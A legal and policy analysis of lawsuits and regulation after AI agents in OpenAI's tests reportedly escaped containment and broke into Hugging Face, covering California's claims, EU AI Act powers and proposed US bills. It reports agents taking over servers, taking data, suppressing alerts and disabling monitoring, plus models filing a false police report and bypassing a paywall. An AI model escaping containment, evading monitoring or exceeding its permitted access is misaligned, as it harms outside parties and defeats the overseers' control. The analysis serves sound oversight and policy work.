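The parties disagree about how much OpenAI knew before the attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued OpenAI on 29 September, alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and taken control of an internal tool on 26 June. It says OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, three days before the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. California alleges only that OpenAI "ignored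 or missed" the signs. Restarting the tests after seeing the signs would have been reckless, whereas missing them would suggest poor monitoring.

### Public nuisance

Under California's Civil Code, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property or the enjoyment of life, and that affects a community or a considerable number of people. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San Jose, the state's Supreme Court required the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. The state must also prove that the defendant's conduct helped cause the nuisance.

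The table matches these elements to the allegations in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, with details from *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| What California must prove | What it alleges |
|---|---|
| Interference with property or public safety | Agents broke into Hugging Face, misused other sites such as the software repository RubyGems, and took data from Australian government websites |
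| A considerable number of people affected | OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and any computer on the internet could be next |
| Substantial harm | Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses |
| Unreasonable conduct | OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight |
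| Causation | OpenAI removed safeguards for testing and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |

An intrusion into a computer is not always a legal injury. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor stopped them from working. *Hamidi* was not a nuisance case, but OpenAI could make a similar argument about agents that only read pages or left messages. The argument would be much weaker for the intrusion at Hugging Face, where agents took over servers and obtained confidential data.

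OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta's press release describes the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". But Rijo (2026) points out in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that the complaint describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outsiders. An agent that escapes its test environment but touches nothing outside OpenAI hasn't interfered with anyone else's property. The 80 incidents are therefore better evidence that OpenAI couldn't reliably contain its agents than that the agents harmed the public.

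Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. California responds that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that these models behaved unpredictably. The closed test environment also supports the state's case, since OpenAI would probably not have built one if it had thought an escape impossible.

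Whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable depends mainly on whether its harm outweighs its social value. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California compares the potential harm with the value of unsafe testing, not with the value of AI as a whole. The state accepts that AI may bring scientific breakthroughs and help guard against cyberattacks. Testing is valuable too, because OpenAI can't learn what a model could do to a network without letting it try. But OpenAI could keep most of those benefits while isolating and monitoring its tests more carefully, and it mainly saves time and money by not doing so.

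Suppose better isolation would cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion intrusion from 5% to 1%. It would prevent $40 million of expected damage a year, so going without it would be unreasonable even if the tests were worth billions. If the isolation also delayed every new model by months, it would cost far more than $20 million and OpenAI would have a better case. A judge will have little solid evidence of what the real numbers are.

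### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of these is enough.

To prove fraudulent practices, California has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular person relied on them. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. According to Headwaters Wire, it also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

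This is probably California's strongest claim, because a judge can compare what OpenAI said with what it did and doesn't have to predict anything. OpenAI's best reply may be that words like "robust" are too vague to be false, but "continuous" is a factual claim that its records can confirm or disprove.

Under the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices, a plaintiff can sue over violations of other laws. California alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other parties' systems without permission. LASST relies on the state's computer crime law, which covers a person who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission. OpenAI can answer that it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. The ban on blaming an autonomous AI helps LASST by removing a defence, but it doesn't prove what the company knew. An agent's reasoning that its conduct was unethical is weak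 evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew.

A plaintiff could also borrow SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks (Fortune, 2026), and bars misleading statements about compliance. Breaking a promise about monitoring would then itself be a violation. However, SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold.

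**Unfair practices.** California courts have used several tests for unfairness, including whether the harm of a practice outweighs its usefulness (much like the test for nuisance) and whether the practice violates a policy that legislators have already adopted. This claim adds little unless the other two claims fail.

### The orders and penalties California wants

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that can appoint and remove the company's board.

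The penalties depend heavily on what counts as one violation. If each of 80 losses of control is a violation by both defendants, the total is $400,000. If each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face is a violation, it is $88 million. Counting misleading statements could lead to a larger total. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual brochures and other communications, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson. But even $88 million is about 0.02% of the $500 billion that OpenAI was worth in October 2025, so the order would matter more than the penalties.

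California also asks for "abatement", which usually means removing an existing hazard. In an earlier nuisance case, the courts made three companies pay into a fund to deal with old lead paint in houses. OpenAI's testing left no such hazard, except perhaps the data that agents took. Abatement here would mostly mean changing future conduct, which makes it hard to distinguish from an injunction.

### Injunctions before and after trial

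A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction in California weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much each side would suffer in the meantime. In *IT Corporation v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, the California Supreme Court set an easier test for governments enforcing a law that expressly allows injunctions, as the Unfair Competition Law does. If the government shows a reasonable probability of winning, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the judge has to compare the actual harms.

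An order to monitor tests properly would hardly do grave harm to OpenAI, whereas an order to stop training new models probably would. California would therefore find it much easier to win a narrow order before trial than a broad one.

The state would also need evidence to get an injunction. It made its allegations "on information and belief", which is only enough to start a lawsuit. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. The judge can order OpenAI to produce more and, as in the NSO case, hold a refusal against it.

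At trial the state would have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. California courts require stronger proof when a nuisance order restricts a person's daily life, but OpenAI has no comparable personal liberty at stake. Since *People v. Englebrecht* (2001), for example, a city has had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that someone belongs to a gang before a gang injunction can bind them.

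WhatsApp had to pass the four-factor test in federal court to get its permanent injunction. A state enforcing the Unfair Competition Law usually doesn't have to prove irreparable injury, because legislators have already decided that violations justify an injunction. But California courts won't forbid conduct that has ended unless it is reasonably likely to happen again.

### Past incidents and new safeguards

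OpenAI can therefore try to defeat an injunction without disputing what happened in July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was adding stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for intervening when agents misbehave. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports and a new framework for identifying misaligned agents.

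If the changes fixed the cause of the attack, the July evidence has little bearing on the next test. A period without reported escapes since then would help OpenAI, but how much depends on whether it would notice another escape. Suppose that agents used to escape ten times a month, and that the new safeguards are equally likely to have cut this to once a month or to have had no effect. Suppose also that OpenAI then reports a month without an escape.

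- If it notices every escape, the safeguards almost certainly worked, because a month with none would be extremely unlikely at the old rate.
- If it notices only one escape in ten, a quiet month raises the chance that they worked from 50% to only about 71%.

The victim noticed the July incident before OpenAI did. California also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise, which California cites as well. These facts are better evidence for an injunction than the total of 80, because they suggest that OpenAI could miss the next incident too. This evidence would be stronger if the agents disabled the monitoring after OpenAI had improved its safeguards.

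OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training its most capable models, and Pusateri said it would not resume until additional safeguards were in place. California alleges that the pause ended on 1 October. Six days may have been enough to make particular repairs, but a judge can't assume that OpenAI will pause again when a rival is about to release a better model. An order would make the new safeguards binding, and OpenAI would lose little if it already intends to keep them.

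Pusateri also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Other developers have had similar incidents. In August, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a security test, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline. Anthropic has also disclosed intrusions by its models.

Pointing to competitors with the same problem is a weak defence. A company usually can't excuse a violation by showing that others commit it too, and a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. The point is stronger as a policy argument. An order against OpenAI alone would raise its costs while rivals carried on as before, and some of the most dangerous testing might happen elsewhere.

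### The use of voluntary disclosures

Much of California's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, some of them voluntary, which gives other developers another reason to publish less.

California's rules of evidence address a similar problem with repairs. A plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, because owners might otherwise be afraid to fix things. A company's published account of what went wrong has much less protection. Aviation regulators offer more protection. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use a report to punish the pilot unless it reveals an accident or a crime. The agency can still act on evidence from other sources.

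Keeping OpenAI's reports out of court would be a bad solution. Hugging Face knew about the attack without them, but outsiders may never learn of incidents that stay inside a company's systems, and no court could consider those incidents without the reports. Voluntary disclosure also seems to have been incomplete even before anyone sued, since only 27 incidents were public while more than 80 were admitted to the state.

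Compulsory reporting would do more to protect honest companies, but SB 53 requires reports of only some critical incidents. In the version legislators passed in 2025, a loss of control generally counts as one only if it kills or injures someone. A court could encourage candour by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly, while still using the facts they disclose to decide what safeguards to order.

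### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

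They too rely on incidents. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite OpenAI's agents, an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another that bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. But these incidents are a long way from the harm that the nonprofits most want to prevent, which is the death of everyone on Earth. To bridge the gap they use the companies' own warnings:

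- Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.
- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, spoke of AI's potential for "civilization destruction".
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world".
- Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

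Courts could probably admit most of these warnings as evidence. The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a serious risk, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. Amodei's 25% estimate is an opinion about the whole future of AI, and he didn't derive it from tests of any model. Altman made his remark months before he helped found OpenAI, so it may not count as the company's statement, and he may have been joking. Companies also list remote risks in documents for investors because they could face lawsuits for leaving them out.

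Suppose a judge accepted the 25% anyway. The benefit of an injunction would depend on how much it reduced that risk. If developers outside the case kept going and a freeze lowered the risk from 25% to 20%, the five-point reduction would still be enormous and would easily justify a freeze under the simple cost rule. But if the freeze put less careful developers in the lead, the risk might rise. None of the executives' warnings helps a judge decide between these possibilities.

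Anthropic's statement about insurance helps show that damages could not make up for a catastrophe, but it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

### Standing, speculative harm and breadth

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California's attorney general has standing automatically, while a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. LASST similarly says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about Hugging Face.

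This theory is stronger in California than it would be in a federal court. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group had spent more than 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The state's Supreme Court held that diverting resources in this way can give an organisation standing if the challenged practice threatens its existing mission and the work isn't preparation for the lawsuit. The nonprofits will probably have to show that they spent resources responding to each defendant's conduct, so time spent on OpenAI's attack would not obviously give them a claim against Google.

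Speculative harm is a more serious obstacle. In *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), a state appeals court held that an injunction requires evidence, not just fear, of a realistic prospect that the defendant will do what the injunction would forbid. In *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court rejected a family's nuisance claim over the electric and magnetic fields from power lines. State regulators had concluded that the evidence did not support a reasonable belief that the fields were a substantial danger.

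The AI cases differ because no regulator has reached such a conclusion about frontier models, and many experts believe the danger is real. California can also point to intrusions that have already happened and ask for protection against further ones. The nonprofits have to persuade a judge that the next model, which may not exist yet, would cause a kind of harm that no model has caused before. Testing is unlikely to settle that question, and the nonprofits bear the burden of proof.

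The proposed freeze is also much broader than the misconduct. It would stop a model that is slightly better at translating or diagnosing disease, and even one that is safer than the model it replaces. "More capable" has no agreed meaning, since a new model can be better at programming and worse at biology. A company risking contempt would be entitled to know which models the order covers. The nonprofits' bond for a preliminary injunction could run to billions of dollars, whereas the state doesn't have to post one.

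LASST's request has nearly the opposite problem. It asks the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" entering computers without authorisation, through its agents or otherwise. This mostly repeats existing law, as did the clause on "illegal purposes" that Judge Hamilton removed from WhatsApp's injunction. The word "knowingly" might also exclude an attack that OpenAI failed to notice. California's proposal to require monitoring and secure test environments is better designed than either, because it addresses the alleged cause of the attack and an inspector could check whether OpenAI had complied.

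Judges may also think it is not their role to order a freeze. California courts can decline to act under the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. In 2025, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI demonstrated certain safety measures. According to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. This argument applies better to the nonprofits' suit than to California's, because courts regularly order companies to take specific precautions.

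### Other states and the first responses

Florida is seeking a restriction between California's order and a freeze. Its Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, asking for an injunction and the abatement of a public nuisance. In September it asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued in October over similar harms and want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody currently knows how to prove that, so such an order could amount to a ban.

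Florida's request for outside oversight is more practical, but its original complaint is about what ChatGPT says to users. To restrict the training of new models on that basis, the state would have to connect what ChatGPT says to problems in how new models are trained, for example by showing that the same management failures caused both.

OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other defendants did not immediately respond. When California sued in mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

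## The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

The hacking incidents behind California's lawsuit are the first real test of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to examine general-purpose AI models, question and fine their developers, and make developers withdraw a model from the European market. Its AI Office does this work. The Act calls the company that develops a model and puts it on the market the model's "provider".

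The US Commerce Department had to adapt an export rule to take Fable 5 offline, whereas the Commission has a law written for AI models. That law sets out each step in advance, but it is vague about what the Commission must show before taking the most drastic one.

### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as making biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of an autonomous model.

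Classification usually starts with the amount of computation used in training. In the Commission's current edition of the Act, Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common estimate of that number is

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the values a model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses it.

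The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but Article 52 requires it to demonstrate that the model does not present systemic risks. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. A careful developer of a powerful model would therefore struggle to avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards. This is reasonable because classification only determines which providers are supervised.

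Winning such an argument will probably be hard. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, contains a similar presumption based on size. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut it and lost in the EU's General Court in 2024.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, but it must then justify the designation itself. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, training data, computation, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. To challenge the original decision, it has to sue within two months.

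Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can still sell the model.

### Compute as a trigger

Compute is a poor proxy for danger. Maldonado argues in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that training-compute thresholds have no strong technical basis. They can miss capable models, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation as training becomes more efficient, or derive a small model from a large one. They also leave out the computation that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini use when they answer a question. At the same time, they will cover more and more unremarkable models. Maldonado cites a projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations, ten times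 the EU's threshold, by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

Defenders of the threshold usually reply that crossing it only opens an inquiry. This does not take a model off the market, the provider can contest the result, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

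This reply is right about restrictions, but it understates how serious classification is, since classification brings permanent duties and a burden of proof that few providers will meet. Still, those duties are much lighter than a suspension, so weaker evidence can justify them. Compute also has a practical advantage, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. That definition is closer to what matters, but a company could not use it to tell, before training ends, whether it must notify the Commission of a model.

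### From suspicion to recall

The Commission prefers to start with informal "compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if the dialogues fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

| Step | Finding needed | What the provider can do | Review by the EU courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the test for systemic risk | Nothing yet, as the Act gives it no right to reply | Probably none, because an alert binds nobody |
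| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary for assessing compliance | Answer, or risk a fine | Probably available, because the provider has to answer |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information gathered is insufficient, or there are systemic risks to investigate | Explain its tests and safeguards, but it must give access | Probably available, because access is compulsory |
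| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate", with a further test for orders to reduce risk | Comment beforehand and offer commitments | The provider can ask the court to annul the measure |
| Fine (Article 101) | A deliberate or negligent breach | Reply to preliminary findings | The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The panel has 60 independent experts, and a simple majority must support an alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Article 90 requires the panel to give facts and reasons for an alert, a fuller explanation than Commerce gave Anthropic in June. But the Commission can act without an alert, and it can make a request under Article 91 without suspecting anything.

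Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting a board of national representatives, appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Office can order an evaluation if a provider gives it insufficient information, so a provider can't avoid one by answering questions badly. The experts could then test a developer's claims themselves, which METR could not do in its October review of Anthropic.

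Article 93 allows three measures. The Commission may tell a provider to comply with its duties on matters such as documentation and copyright. It may order the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It may also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the article does not repeat the requirement of an evaluation or a serious concern for this measure. Read literally, the article requires stronger grounds for ordering a provider to reduce a risk than for ordering it to remove the model.

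Legislators can hardly have intended that. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats the powers as an escalating sequence, with withdrawal as the most extreme. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson also spoke of "extreme cases". A court would probably reach the same result through the principle of proportionality.

No court has yet interpreted "serious and substantiated concern". It seems to be a higher standard than the panel's "reason to suspect", because the concern has to come from an evaluation and be supported by evidence. But, as with "significant risk" in the benzene case, a well-supported 5% chance of catastrophe could surely meet it.

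Before imposing a measure, the Commission normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to comment, though it can skip this if the matter is urgent. Unlike the bills now before the US Congress, the Act has no separate emergency procedure for models. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission may make them binding and close the case. In June, Anthropic got Fable 5 back through a similar bargain, but without a procedure that let either side know what to expect.

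The Act calls these measures "requests", and the sanction for refusing one is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. If it earned more than that from the model in Europe, it might be tempted to refuse, although the Commission could presumably bring another case if it kept refusing.

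### The first requests and the research exemption

The Commission has so far used only the power to request information. In late August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies. Some requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

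OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

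The companies have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI's agents got out of the laboratory by accident.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the text, because a company puts a model on the market by supplying it to customers, which is different from the model breaking into someone's servers. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument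 is better because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its use. It would be strongest if the company was testing a version of a model already on sale.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, a recall would be an ill-suited remedy because withdrawing a model from European customers would not stop its developer from testing the next one in California with the safeguards off. Binding commitments on isolation and monitoring, similar to the order California wants, would address the cause.

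The AI Office may also lack the staff for many such cases. Only 40 people there worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office in July, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, etailment reported. Until those are ready, it will depend heavily on what developers tell it.

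### Proportionality and American deference

A provider that objects to a measure can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul it, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Proportionality would probably be its main argument. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on giving hormones to livestock, the Court of Justice explained that a measure must

- be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim,
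- be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and
- not cause disadvantages out of proportion to the aim.

If the Commission had withdrawn Fable 5 over Amazon's jailbreak, Anthropic could have argued that withdrawal would achieve little because the marginal risk was low, that its new classifier was a milder option, and that withdrawal would also affect everyone who used the model lawfully. American export law gave Anthropic little chance to make these arguments in court.

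EU judges apply proportionality to every measure, whether or not the legislation mentions it. American courts, by contrast, generally require an agency to choose the least burdensome measure only when a statute does, as both procurement statutes did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Otherwise an agency mostly has to explain its choice and address the obvious alternatives.

In practice, the difference is smaller than this suggests, because EU judges also defer to regulators on complex technical questions and usually intervene only if the error is manifest. But in *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. The Commission had blocked a merger because it predicted that a drinks-carton maker would use its market power to dominate machines for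 plastic bottles. The case is a useful precedent for AI because the Commission was forecasting what a company would do.

Other cases concern how much uncertainty is acceptable. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed that might have made human infections harder to treat, although the EU's scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The court held that regulators could act before they had proof, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. The plurality in the American benzene case drew a similar line. In *BASF Agro* (2018), the General Court annulled restrictions on an insecticide because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and of doing nothing. That is close to requiring a regulator to estimate both sides of the cost rule. Both General Court judgments rest on the precautionary principle, which the courts developed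 for health and the environment. It is unsettled how far they would extend it to cyberattacks by AI.

A provider would probably have to comply with a restriction or recall while it challenged the measure in court. EU judges can suspend a measure, but only if the provider shows that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and they rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable. ByteDance failed to get its designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act suspended.

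### National authorities and AI systems

The Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise many of the AI systems that companies build with them. Under Article 79, a national authority with "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban the system in its own country. Other governments and the Commission usually have three months to object, and if none does, the rest of the EU must restrict the system too.

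This process requires both a risk and a breach. For high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, Article 82 also lets an authority act against a system that follows every rule but is still dangerous.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, left these articles and the Commission's powers over models unchanged. But it gave the AI Office exclusive control of most systems that a company builds on its own model, probably including ChatGPT. A national authority that suspects such a system of breaking the rules has to ask the AI Office to act, and may wait four months to hear whether it will.

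For these systems, the AI Office can open an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, inspect offices and impose daily penalties. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge may consider only whether the coercive measures are arbitrary or excessive, not whether the inspection is necessary. The same amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a national authority that finds a risky system may have no breach to act on.

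### The military exclusion

The Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. The Act therefore exempts an autonomous drone sold only to armies and an AI agent built only to attack enemy networks, even if a private contractor runs the agent.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Under the Act's recitals, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes remains subject to the Act, and law enforcement is not an exempt purpose. If a company built an AI version of Pegasus, a sale to an intelligence agency for national security could be exempt, but a sale to the police for ordinary investigations would not be. The exemption also mentions only systems, not models. The Commission could therefore probably evaluate a general-purpose model on the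 European market even if an army also uses it, but not the army's own system.

As a result, the Act restricts systems designed for attack less than ordinary products that someone might use for attack. Governments can restrict exempt systems under their own laws. EU export rules also let a national authority require a licence for a cyber-surveillance tool by informing the exporter that the buyer may use it for repression. This is much like the "is informed" letter that Commerce sent Anthropic.

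## Emergency powers proposed in the US Congress

Congress has never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used an export rule against Fable 5 in June 2026. In July, House members introduced two bills that would create a power to stop such models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security act after something has gone wrong.

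Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. Most of its 74 pages concern routine supervision, such as published safety plans, incident reports and, for the largest developers, licensed outside evaluators. The emergency power is in section 8.

### What the secretary of commerce would have to find

Section 8 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It does not cover a company that builds attack agents on a model it rents, so the secretary could act against that company only by ordering the model's developer to cut off its access.

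The bill defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model

- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available,
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or
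- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill's words "not publicly available" make marginal risk relevant, but it is unclear how much. After the June order, Anthropic pointed out that Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Under the bill, Anthropic could argue that such help is publicly available. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). The government could therefore reply that comparisons with other AI models don't count.

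"Foreseeable and material" has no number attached. As in the benzene case, the risk that the secretary has to establish may itself be small.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm, so it can be present even if the harm might not happen for years, as with a bridge that has a cracked beam. On this reading, "imminent" excludes little beyond dangers that the developer has already removed and dangers from models that nobody is close to building.

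### The length of an order and the ways to challenge it

The secretary could suspend a model's development, its release or the developer's internal use of it, entirely or in part. An order could, for example, bar one group of customers from using a model, or forbid tests without certain security measures. By default, it would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the suspended model's output. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

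The procedure has four stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts.
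4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington, and then in the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

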